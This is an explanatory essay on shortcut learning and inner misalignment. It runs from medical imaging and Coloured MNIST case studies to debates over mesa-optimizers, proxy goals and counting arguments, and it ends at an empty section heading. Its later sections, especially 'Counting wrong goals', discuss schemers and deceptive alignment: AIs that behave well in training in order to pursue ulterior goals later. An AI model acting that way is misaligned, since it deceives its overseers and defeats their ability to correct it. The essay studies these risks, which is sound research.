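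A rule that calls a lesion malignant whenever there is a ruler in the photograph gets 475 of the malignant photographs and 475 of the benign ones right, a score of 95%. The shape cue alone scores 85%. A model could also combine the two. To find the best combination, suppose the cues are independent within each class, so that among malignant lesions, for example, those with a ruler are just as likely to have a suspicious shape as those without.

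A ruler is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common in malignant photographs as in benign ones, and a suspicious shape is 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 times as common. These numbers are called likelihood ratios. The two classes are equally large, so the odds of malignancy start at 1. A ruler multiplies the odds by 19, and its absence divides them by 19. For a suspicious shape, the factor is 5.67. The table gives the results, with the expected number of photographs rounded.

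| Photograph | Malignant | Benign | Odds of malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, suspicious shape | 404 | 4 | 108 |
| Ruler, harmless shape | 71 | 21 | 3.35 |
| No ruler, suspicious shape | 21 | 71 | 0.30 |
| No ruler, harmless shape | 4 | 404 | 0.009 |

The most accurate rule classifies a lesion as malignant when the odds of malignancy are above 1, which happens exactly when there is a ruler. A suspicious lesion without a ruler has odds of 5.67/19 = 0.30, so the rule classifies it as benign. Shape never changes the classification once the ruler is taken into account, so a model that already uses the ruler gains no accuracy by also learning about shape.

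The developer then releases the model as a phone app. Its users' photographs contain no rulers, so the model calls every lesion benign. Among 1,000 photographs, 100 show malignant lesions. The model misses all of them but is right about the 900 benign lesions, so its accuracy is 90%. The shape cue alone would have found 85 of the cancers and raised 135 false alarms, for an accuracy of 85%. A developer who compared only accuracy would therefore keep the current model, even though it finds no cancers.

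Most training methods score the probabilities a model gives, not just its final answers, and shape does improve those probabilities. A model that had learned both cues would give a lesion without a ruler a 23% chance of malignancy if its shape was suspicious and about 1% if it wasn't. A clinic that used this model and referred everyone above 10% would find the same 85 cancers as the shape cue. But a model that had learned only the ruler would give every phone photograph the same 5%, so no threshold could separate the malignant lesions in them from the benign ones.

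The problem was already detectable in the training set, where the model misclassified all 25 malignant photographs without a ruler. These errors barely lowered overall accuracy because the group was so small, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, would have shown them.

The labels were correct and the training objective penalizes missed cancers, so this is inner misalignment under the broad definition. In the pictures of stars and moons, position predicted the label only as well as shape did. Here the ruler predicts the label better than the core feature does, so even a training method with no simplicity bias (a preference for simple rules) would favor the ruler.

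### Coloured MNIST

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset with the same structure to test whether a different training method could avoid the shortcut. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labeled each image 0 if the digit was 0 to 4 and 1 if it was 5 to 9. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that a model that identified every digit correctly could match only 75% of the labels.

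Next they coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched 80% of the labels in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment they reversed the correlation, so the colour matched only 10% of the labels. The noise in the labels makes colour a better predictor than shape in training. Without the noise, the shape of the digit would predict every label, and colour would add no information.

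Their alternative to ordinary training looks for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. The version they ran minimizes

$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, which produces one number for each image, and $R^e$ is its average error in environment $e$. The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the second is a penalty with weight $\lambda$. In the penalty, a number $w$ multiplies all the network's outputs. Raising $w$ above 1 makes the network more confident, and lowering it below 1 makes it less confident. The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved away from 1, so it is zero when the network is already as confident as it should be there.

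A network that relied on colour would incur the penalty. If it was 85% confident, it would be overconfident in the environment where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and underconfident in the one where it does so 90% of the time. A network that relied on the digit could be 75% confident in both environments and incur no penalty.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
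|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network did far worse than guessing on the test images because it mostly followed the colour. If the two training environments are equally large, no rule based on colour and digit can score above 85% on them, so the network probably reached 87.4% by also memorising some individual images. Invariant training lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. The greyscale network did better still, but someone had to know that colour was the shortcut before removing it. The invariant method used only the fact that the strength of the correlation differed between environments.

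Other researchers soon found that the method was less dependable than this result suggested. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried it, with the original code, on a different coloured version of MNIST that had two colours for each label. It divided the training data into environments in two ways. In the first, each environment had a fixed colour per label. In the second, the environments mixed the two colours in proportions of 60:40 and 40:60. Invariant training did no better than ordinary training either time, while a greyscale network worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also covers cases where colour, rather than the digit, has the stable relation to the label, and the practical version of the method fails most clearly in those cases.

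Arjovsky and colleagues proved, for linear models but not for neural networks, that invariance across the training environments extends to new ones. The number of environments the proof requires grows with the number of parameters in the representation. Their experiment still shows that differences between environments contain information about which feature is spurious, and that ordinary training on pooled data does not use this information.

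### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

In a popular story about shortcuts, an army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The photos with tanks showed cloudy days and the others showed sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. The story has no firm source and its details vary between tellings, so it isn't good evidence that this ever happened. Researchers have documented the same kind of failure much better in medicine.

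Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for an external test. Together the three sources supplied 158,323 images. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

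The performance measure was the AUC, or AUROC, which is the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

When tested on each training hospital separately, the same network had an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, both lower than its AUC on the mixture. Most X-rays with pneumonia in the mixture came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from NIH, so recognising the hospital was often enough to rank an X-ray with pneumonia above one without. A trivial model that ranked the images only by hospital, ignoring their contents, had an AUC of 0.861.

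Another network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right, but removing it wouldn't have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

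None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut. Its drop in performance in Indiana could have had other causes, since most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines used on inpatients and all the Indiana ones came from outpatients. The criteria for a positive label were also looser at Mount Sinai, where a radiologist only had to mention pneumonia as a possibility.

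Zech and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled the amount of confounding. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
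|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, in either direction, the better it did on held-out images from the training hospitals. The researchers set the rates, so this is good evidence that the imbalance caused the higher internal scores. The evidence that the imbalance worsened performance in Indiana is weaker. The Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the most imbalanced group, 0.552 to 0.730, overlaps the interval for the balanced group, 0.645 to 0.819.

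Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers only noticed this when they looked through the images by hand.

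The confounding was even stronger in the data for early COVID-19 detectors. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that many developers had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave et al. built a similar dataset, with 408 positive images that others had collected from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH.

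Their network did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They also trained a network on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published both. It did well on held-out Spanish images and badly on the first dataset. Comparing environments can't help much with data like these, because each source contains only one label, so methods that remove whatever reveals an image's source would also remove the signs of disease.

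As with pneumonia, something other than a shortcut might explain the poor external results. Images chosen for publication may show the disease more clearly, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap between internal and external performance remained, and simpler networks showed it too.

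The researchers then edited images to test what the network had learned. Maps of the regions that most affected the network's answer often highlighted the left and right markers, which had different styles in the two sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker from the positive X-ray and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of an X-ray also raised the estimate, which suggests that the network used the patient's position.

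Such edits show that the markers affect the network's answers, but not how much of its accuracy depends on them. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. They measured that half of it disappeared in Spain, and they discount part of the other half because some possible shortcuts work in both places. Even in external images, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either happens to predict COVID-19 at the new hospital, a network that relies on it will pass an external test.

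Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a particular shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, shares its name with the project that supplied DeGrave's Spanish positives. DeGrave's negatives came from elsewhere, and a clean collection can become confounded when it is combined with another.

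### Gene mutations in tumour slides

The X-ray studies used older networks, but a 2026 study found similar problems with recent models in cancer pathology. Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of a tumour under a microscope and grade it by how abnormal the tissue looks. Detecting a particular mutation normally takes a separate molecular test. Developers have trained networks to predict the result of that test from an image of the slide, which would be faster and cheaper.

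Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such predictors in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Nature Biomedical Engineering), using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a mutation, that can guide treatment. The researchers distinguished an ideal model, which detects a biomarker only by its own effects on the tissue, from a confounded one, which also uses tumour grade or other mutations (The Pathologist, *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?*, 2026).

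Biomarkers often occur together. Colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a form of genetic instability, frequently have a mutation in the gene BRAF. A network trained to find BRAF mutations can therefore score well by recognising MSI. The confusion matters for treatment because MSI predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, while the common BRAF mutation is treated with drugs that act on the BRAF protein and related proteins.

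The researchers checked for this by stratifying, which means measuring performance separately in groups of patients who match on the suspected shortcut. If a network relied on MSI to find BRAF mutations, it should do worse among patients who all have MSI. The AUC fell substantially when they stratified BRAF predictions by MSI and when they stratified MSI predictions by BRAF, according to their replies to reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026).

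Grade had a similar effect. For mutations in the gene TP53 in breast cancer, the AUC was 0.84 across all grades and about 0.73 for separate models each trained on a single grade. Those models were trained on fewer patients, which could account for some of the drop. But in endometrial cancer, the researchers tested a single TP53 model, and its AUC fell from 0.83 for all patients to 0.77 for those with high-grade tumours. In a second collection of endometrial tumours, where grade and TP53 mutations were related differently, the corresponding AUCs were 0.61 and 0.53.

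One reviewer asked whether the results depended on the team's choice of modelling methods. The researchers had started with two established methods for analysing slides. For the revision they added models built on TITAN, a large model pretrained on 330,000 slides, and found the same pattern, including in the endometrial figures above. A model trained to predict all the biomarkers together was also vulnerable. Its AUC for TP53 in endometrial cancer fell from 0.86 for all patients to 0.77 for high-grade tumours, and from 0.74 to 0.60 in the second collection.

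Another reviewer called the study observational and suggested that differences between patient populations might explain some of its results. The researchers repeated one analysis on the 717 white patients in the breast cancer data. The AUC for oestrogen receptor status, another biomarker, was 0.85 for all of them and 0.66 for those with grade 1 tumours, so differences in race couldn't explain the drop.

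Stratifying gives weaker evidence about cause than an experiment does. Zech and colleagues changed how strongly the hospital predicted the disease, and DeGrave and colleagues changed the images, but Dawood and colleagues compared existing groups of patients. A lower AUC within a grade shows that differences between grades contributed to the overall figure. It doesn't show which features the network responded to, or that grade is a confounder in the strict sense. If a mutation makes a tumour look more abnormal, grade is one of its effects, and comparing tumours of the same grade removes some of the real signal along with the shortcut. A developer would still have reason to worry, because the relation between grade and mutation varied between the two endometrial collections.

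A simpler comparison, with tumour grade alone, avoids some of these difficulties. AI systems scored just over 80% on certain prediction tasks, and grade scored about 75%, according to the University of Warwick's March 2026 press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. The figures are labelled accuracy in the release but are probably AUCs, which the study reports. On those tasks, the network improved on the pathologist's grade by only about five points. This doesn't prove that it used grade, since two predictors can score alike for different reasons, but it makes the 80% less impressive.

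Slides may still contain information about mutations. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, concludes that AI can extract molecular information from routine slides. A network can use some of that information and still get much of its score from grade, just as a model in the skin example could learn about shape and still rely mainly on the ruler. Dawood and colleagues accept a role for these models in screening patients, with a molecular test to confirm the result.

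Slides have their own equivalents of the X-ray markers. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, another recent review, lists staining, scanner optics, image compression and tissue thickness among the things that differ between laboratories. It describes one team that trained its network to disregard three possible sources of bias: the project a sample came from, the sample's position on the slide, and the glass slide itself.

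## Why training can settle on the shortcut

In the skin example, the model relied on the ruler because the ruler predicted the label better than lesion shape did. A model can also rely on a shortcut when the core feature predicts the label just as well, or better. The general argument for expecting this has four premises. First, many rules fit the training data but give different answers on other data. Second, training makes some of these rules more likely than others, for reasons unrelated to what the designers intended. Third, the more likely rule is often a proxy for the intended one. Fourth, a model's competence can carry over to new conditions when its goal doesn't.

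Experiments strongly support the premises about competing rules and biased training. Good evidence also shows that classifiers learn shortcuts when the shortcuts are simple, but for the goals of advanced AI systems, that premise rests mostly on informal arguments. In small game environments, researchers have seen agents remain competent while no longer pursuing the intended goal. These results show that this can happen, but not how often it would in more capable systems.

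### Many rules fit the same data

Suppose each input to a model consists of ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible inputs, and the designers label 100 of them yes or no. A rule that fits the training data perfectly must match those 100 labels, but it can give either answer on each of the other 924 inputs. There are $2^{924}$ such rules, or about $10^{278}$, and only one of them gives the answer the designers intended on every input.

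A task is underspecified when the data and the training method don't settle which of several equally good rules the model will learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention to this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, reporting that models with equally good test scores can differ under stress tests, which cover conditions that an ordinary held-out set leaves out. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by counting how many models one can train on the same data under constraints that make them differ. It concludes that low training error can't guarantee good results out of distribution, and that designers need to supply further information about the task.

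Real networks can fit their training data with rules that work very badly on new data. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on a validation set while still learning the training set. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on the test data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad parameter settings were close to the settings it found.

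Belrose and Pope find this reassuring, since training avoided the many bad rules it could have learned. They also cite John Miller and colleagues, who found across many tasks that a model's performance on familiar data predicts its performance on fairly different data. So underspecification may cause trouble less often than one would expect from the number $2^{924}$. But a rule that relies on a shortcut can also score 98.5% on held-out data, because those data usually contain the shortcut too. We can't tell from either finding which of the high-scoring rules training will produce.

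### A calculation with two features

A very small model shows how training can favour one feature over another that predicts the label equally well. Every input is a pair of numbers $(3y, y)$, where the label $y$ is either 1 or −1. The first number is the shortcut, and the second, which is smaller in magnitude, is the core feature. A linear classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results to get a score $s$, and outputs the sign of $s$. The weights $(0, 1)$ use only the core feature, the weights $(1, 0)$ use only the shortcut, and both classify every training input correctly.

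Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Let the loss be $\ell(ys)$, which falls as the score moves further towards the correct side. One step of size $\eta$ on an input $x$ is then

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\ell'(ys)\,y\,x = w + \eta\,|\ell'(ys)|\,(3, 1)$$

The last form follows because $\ell'$ is negative and $y \cdot (3y, y) = (3, 1)$ for both labels. Every step therefore adds some multiple of $(3, 1)$. If the weights start at zero, they end up as $c\,(3, 1)$ for some positive $c$, and the score of a training input is

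$$s = 3c \cdot 3y + c \cdot y = 9cy + cy$$

The shortcut contributes nine times as much to the score as the core feature, because its value is three times as large and its weight grew three times as fast. If the features conflict, as in the input $(3, -1)$, the score is $9c - c = 8c$, and the classifier follows the shortcut.

The first feature had more influence on the score because of its units, not because it was more important to the task. If the designers had divided it by three before training, the two weights would have grown equally and the score for a conflicting input would have been zero.

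The shortcut can also dominate early in training when it predicts the label less well than the core feature. Suppose the first number, the shortcut, has the right sign in only 90% of the examples, and the second, the core feature, always does. A first step that averages over all the examples changes the weights in proportion to $(3 \times 0.8, 1)$, or $(2.4, 1)$. The shortcut then contributes 7.2 units to the score for every unit from the core feature, so the classifier gets every conflicting example wrong. With the usual logistic loss, those mistakes then have the largest effect on each step, and with enough training the classifier follows the core feature. If the shortcut matches the label perfectly, there are no conflicting examples to correct the classifier. A large network may also memorise the exceptions, as the network trained on coloured digits seems to have done.

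One branch of theory describes the training of deep networks in a similar way to that of linear classifiers. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. For the classifier above, the kernel multiplies the matching features of two inputs and adds the products, so the larger feature again counts nine times as much. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) identifies shortcuts with the patterns this kernel weights most heavily, mainly for linear networks.

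### Which features networks learn first

Features in real data have no directly readable size, so researchers distinguish a feature's predictivity (how well it matches the label in training) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it). In the calculation above, both features had perfect predictivity, and the larger one was more available.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues tested how strongly availability alone can influence which features a network uses. They built inputs from several blocks of numbers, each of which could predict the label. In one dataset, a single straight cut through the simplest block separated the classes, whereas each of the other blocks needed a rule with five pieces. After training, the researchers randomised different blocks to see which ones the networks used. Randomising the simplest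 block reduced the AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing, while randomising all the complex blocks left it at 1.0. The networks had ignored the complex blocks, even though any one of them was enough to solve the task, and adding more of them didn't help. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and sequential networks.

This experiment suggests that a network may not use a complex core feature at all if a simple shortcut predicts the label equally well. Using both would have protected the networks when the shortcut failed, but nothing in training pushed them to do so once the loss was low.

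Hermann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested more natural images. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds in front of land or water, and the task is to classify the bird. The researchers set the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. Suppose the background matches the label 90% of the time and, given the label, is independent of the bird. The bird gives odds of 99 to 1 and the background gives 9 to 1. When they conflict, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the bird, so an ideal classifier would follow the bird.

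The trained networks depended on the background more than this ideal classifier would. Their accuracy was lower when bird and background disagreed, and the gap widened as the background became more predictive. Predictivity couldn't explain the size of the effect, so Hermann and colleagues concluded that the background was more available. Directly changing the background's availability also changed the networks' accuracy on conflicting images. In the ruler example, by contrast, following the shortcut was the most accurate rule.

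By the measure in the more recent paper *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, a shortcut becomes more available when it correlates more strongly with the label, so availability and predictivity are not fully separate. The measure can miss a shortcut when there are several. In a test on Waterbirds, the network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly, and the measure could detect only the faster one.

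Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several measures that others have used. Some count a feature as simple if it varies slowly as the input changes, some if a short program can compute it, and some if a linear classifier can read it from the network before training. These measures can conflict. For example, a short program can compute whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, but changing any single bit reverses the answer, so this feature is very complex by the slow-variation measure. *Sometimes less is more* uses tasks of this kind, called parity tasks, and controls how available a feature is by the number of bits involved.

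The lack of an agreed definition weakens predictions more than it weakens the experiments. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used semi-synthetic datasets such as coloured MNIST because features are easier to define there. Their paper gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that there is still no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and that any definition has to compare features with each other. A developer can therefore expect a bias towards simple features but cannot say in advance which feature of a new dataset the network will treat as simple.

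Simplicity bias is also part of why networks generalize, since a network without it might memorize every example. But it can do harm even when there is no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a model can perform worse on one group than another, even in balanced data, only because that group's examples are more complex for it.

### Why a proxy may be easier to learn than the goal

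A bias towards available features leads to misalignment only if the available rule differs from the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect the two to differ in mesa-optimizers, which are models that search for actions that score well on an objective of their own. They offer these reasons as hypotheses and say that no complete theory exists.

The simplest reason is that alternative objectives can outnumber the intended one. If ten other objectives are indistinguishable from the base objective in the training environment, a model can be pseudo-aligned in ten ways and robustly aligned in only one. This applies the earlier argument from underspecification to objectives.

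Proxies can also reduce the reasoning a model has to do. An agent that cared only about the base objective would have to work out, in each new situation, which of its options would serve that objective. Training can do some of this work in advance by selecting an agent that values things that reliably lead to a good score. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation. In their example, a child who dislikes pain has a direct reason to avoid stubbing its toe, while a child who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to realise that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

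Pain also comes immediately, while the effect on reproduction takes twenty years. Proxies often give earlier and more frequent feedback than the intended goal. If a game rewards an agent only for leaving a long maze, an agent that values opening doors gets feedback on its progress many times before it reaches the exit. This proxy is useful only while opening doors leads to the exit, but it could be easier to learn than the goal of reaching the exit.

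According to Hubinger and colleagues, even an imperfect proxy can raise an agent's score if it leaves more computation for planning. In more complex environments, proxies save more computation, and there are more potential proxies. Limiting a model's computing time might make it less likely to search at all, but would also favour proxies in any model that still searched.

Training can also settle on a proxy because it tends to favour rules with short descriptions, and a proxy that refers directly to something in the input can be short. Early humans, for example, could see food and feel pain, but nothing they saw would have taught them about DNA. Caring about genetic fitness as such would have required an inborn description of DNA and of whatever affects its spread.

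The last argument is that agents might become competent at pursuing proxies first and aligned later, if at all. Gradient descent improves each part of a model given the other parts that already exist. An agent that pursues a proxy has to predict how its actions affect the proxy. A robustly aligned agent may need that ability too, along with the ability to relate the proxy to the base objective. The second ability is useless until the first one works.

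More varied training might complete that later step. Hubinger and colleagues discuss choosing environments that expose every objective easier to learn than the base objective, but they expect this to become exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex. If an objective's length in bits measures how hard it is to learn, a 20-bit objective has about a million shorter rivals, and a 30-bit objective has about a billion. However, one new situation can rule out many rivals at once. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that moving the coin in a few percent of training levels was enough to correct a game-playing agent that had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

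These arguments apply best when the intended goal is far removed from anything in the input. They apply less well to a task like digit recognition, where the shape of the digit may be the simplest feature left that predicts the label once an engineer has removed the colour.

### Evolution as an analogy

The pain and DNA examples come from the comparison with evolution, the most common analogy for inner misalignment. If the analogy holds, evolution is a real case in which a search using one criterion produced agents that search using another.

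Some researchers cite human evolution as a reason to expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly leap ahead and its alignment fails to keep up. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human abilities outran evolution for reasons specific to evolution. The animals in each generation together perform billions of steps of learning during their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and evolution only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. To recreate these conditions, an AI developer would have to deliberately build an inner optimizer whose objective omitted human values, and give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process.

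Gradient descent changes the weights that compute a model's behaviour, so it controls what the model learns far more directly than evolution controlled what a brain learned. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's standard is too strict, because if we could no longer learn from a historical case once we understood its particular mechanism, we would have to discard most arguments from comparable cases.

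Other critics deny that evolution failed to align humans with genetic fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges evolution by how well humans score on genetic fitness, and says they are near an all-time high. It also argues that making people think explicitly about fitness would probably have worked badly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that most people want a future with many people like themselves, so humans are at least partly aligned with spreading their genes.

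A high score doesn't show that the goals match. The agent in the red-door mazes also had a perfect score until someone painted the doors blue. But the critics are right that the match between human desires and fitness is a matter of degree, and we can't infer from the analogy how close a match to expect from gradient descent.

A comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that the relationship between the reward circuitry in a person's brain and the values that person learns over a lifetime is a closer analogy than evolution. Brains and language models both start as networks with partly random connections and learn by prediction and reinforcement. The commenter thinks this analogy leads to different conclusions, and that experiments on language models are better evidence than either analogy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who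 use the evolution analogy to argue that advanced AIs would have alien preferences, offer no theory that data could test.

Evolution is therefore good evidence that selection can produce agents whose goals differ from the selection criterion, but only weak evidence about how likely this is in machine learning.

### Counting wrong goals

Some researchers have tried to estimate how likely training is to produce a wrong goal by counting the goals that fit the training data. They argue that many wrong goals fit and few right ones do, so training will probably produce a wrong one. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming applies this argument to schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to pursue ulterior goals later. In this version, almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas a model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Carlsmith finds a looser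 version more persuasive. There seem to be many ways to get a schemer, so unless someone can explain why training wouldn't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. In one experiment they cite, a network was trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so nearly all the functions that fit those examples get nearly all the other pairs wrong, yet the network learned to add. Larger networks can represent even more of these bad functions, but they usually generalize better.

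They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw a random chord across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles through it, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Similarly, a count of possible goals means little until we know how training samples them.

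Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or parameter settings that implement a function, not the functions themselves. Suppose every program is 20 bits long and any bits it doesn't need have no effect. A rule that needs 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 programs implement it, while only 32 programs implement a rule that needs 15 bits. Memorising a long table of answers takes many bits, so this way of counting predicts that networks will generalise. It also favours a wrong goal over the right one if the wrong goal is simpler.

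One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity. Another answered that under any reasonable weighting, the goals that generalize badly still vastly outnumber the ones that generalize well. The first commenter objected that that argument would also rule out image classification, speech synthesis and helpful chatbots, all of which work.

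In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author settled between these positions, accepting that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training actually works. The author's example is that a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet selection made legs common. We don't know whether training can do the same for the goals we want.

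Belrose and Pope are right that a count alone doesn't give a probability. But their evidence shows only that networks avoid overfitting, and a network that avoids overfitting can still rely on a shortcut. The evidence also doesn't justify their very low probability, perhaps 0.1% or less, of scheming arising spontaneously, although they have other arguments for that figure.

With deceptive alignment, almost any goal would fit the training data, because an AI that understood its training and could plan around it could serve almost any goal by behaving well in training. A commenter who defends counting possible goals on these grounds concedes that the count provides negligible evidence if we have other reasons to rule out such scheming.

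### What rewards reinforce and what pretraining supplies

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. His argument was about reinforcement learning methods that make an agent's actions more likely when reward follows them. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may never represent the reward, so there is no reason to assume it will come to want the button pressed.

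On this view, there is no special reason to expect the agent to pursue the training objective. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it, as redness did in the door mazes. This supports the premise that many rules fit. But the result isn't necessarily bad, because a robot that simply puts rubbish in bins is what the trainer wanted.

Turner's claim is narrower than his slogan suggests. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question that followed his essay, notes that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest candidates are planning systems that explicitly choose actions by their predicted reward. For these systems, the danger comes more from flaws in the reward than from a spurious correlation.

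Pretraining matters because what reward can strengthen also depends on what the model already computes. Experiments on simplicity bias usually start from a network with random weights, which has to learn every feature from scratch. A language model has already learned from human text to represent ideas such as honesty, theft and politeness. If such an idea is easy to read from the network before fine-tuning, it is highly available by one of the measures above, and a few examples may be enough to tie the model's behaviour to it. The intended rule could then be easier to learn than an odd proxy that fits the same examples.

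Chatbots provide some support for this. They follow instructions unlike any in their training, and a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that they follow instructions in other languages even when the instruction examples were in English. The training data fitted both "do what the user asks" and "do what the user asks in English", but the first was apparently easier to learn.

But human text also contains many unintended concepts. A pretrained model can already represent what its user believes, what a rater would like to hear and what a reward is. Turner argued that an agent early in training wouldn't think about reward and so couldn't learn to seek it, but he later accepted that this reasoning fails for language models, which know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining therefore makes bizarre proxies less likely, but it protects much less against a familiar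 concept that happens to accompany the intended one.

### When competence outlasts the goal

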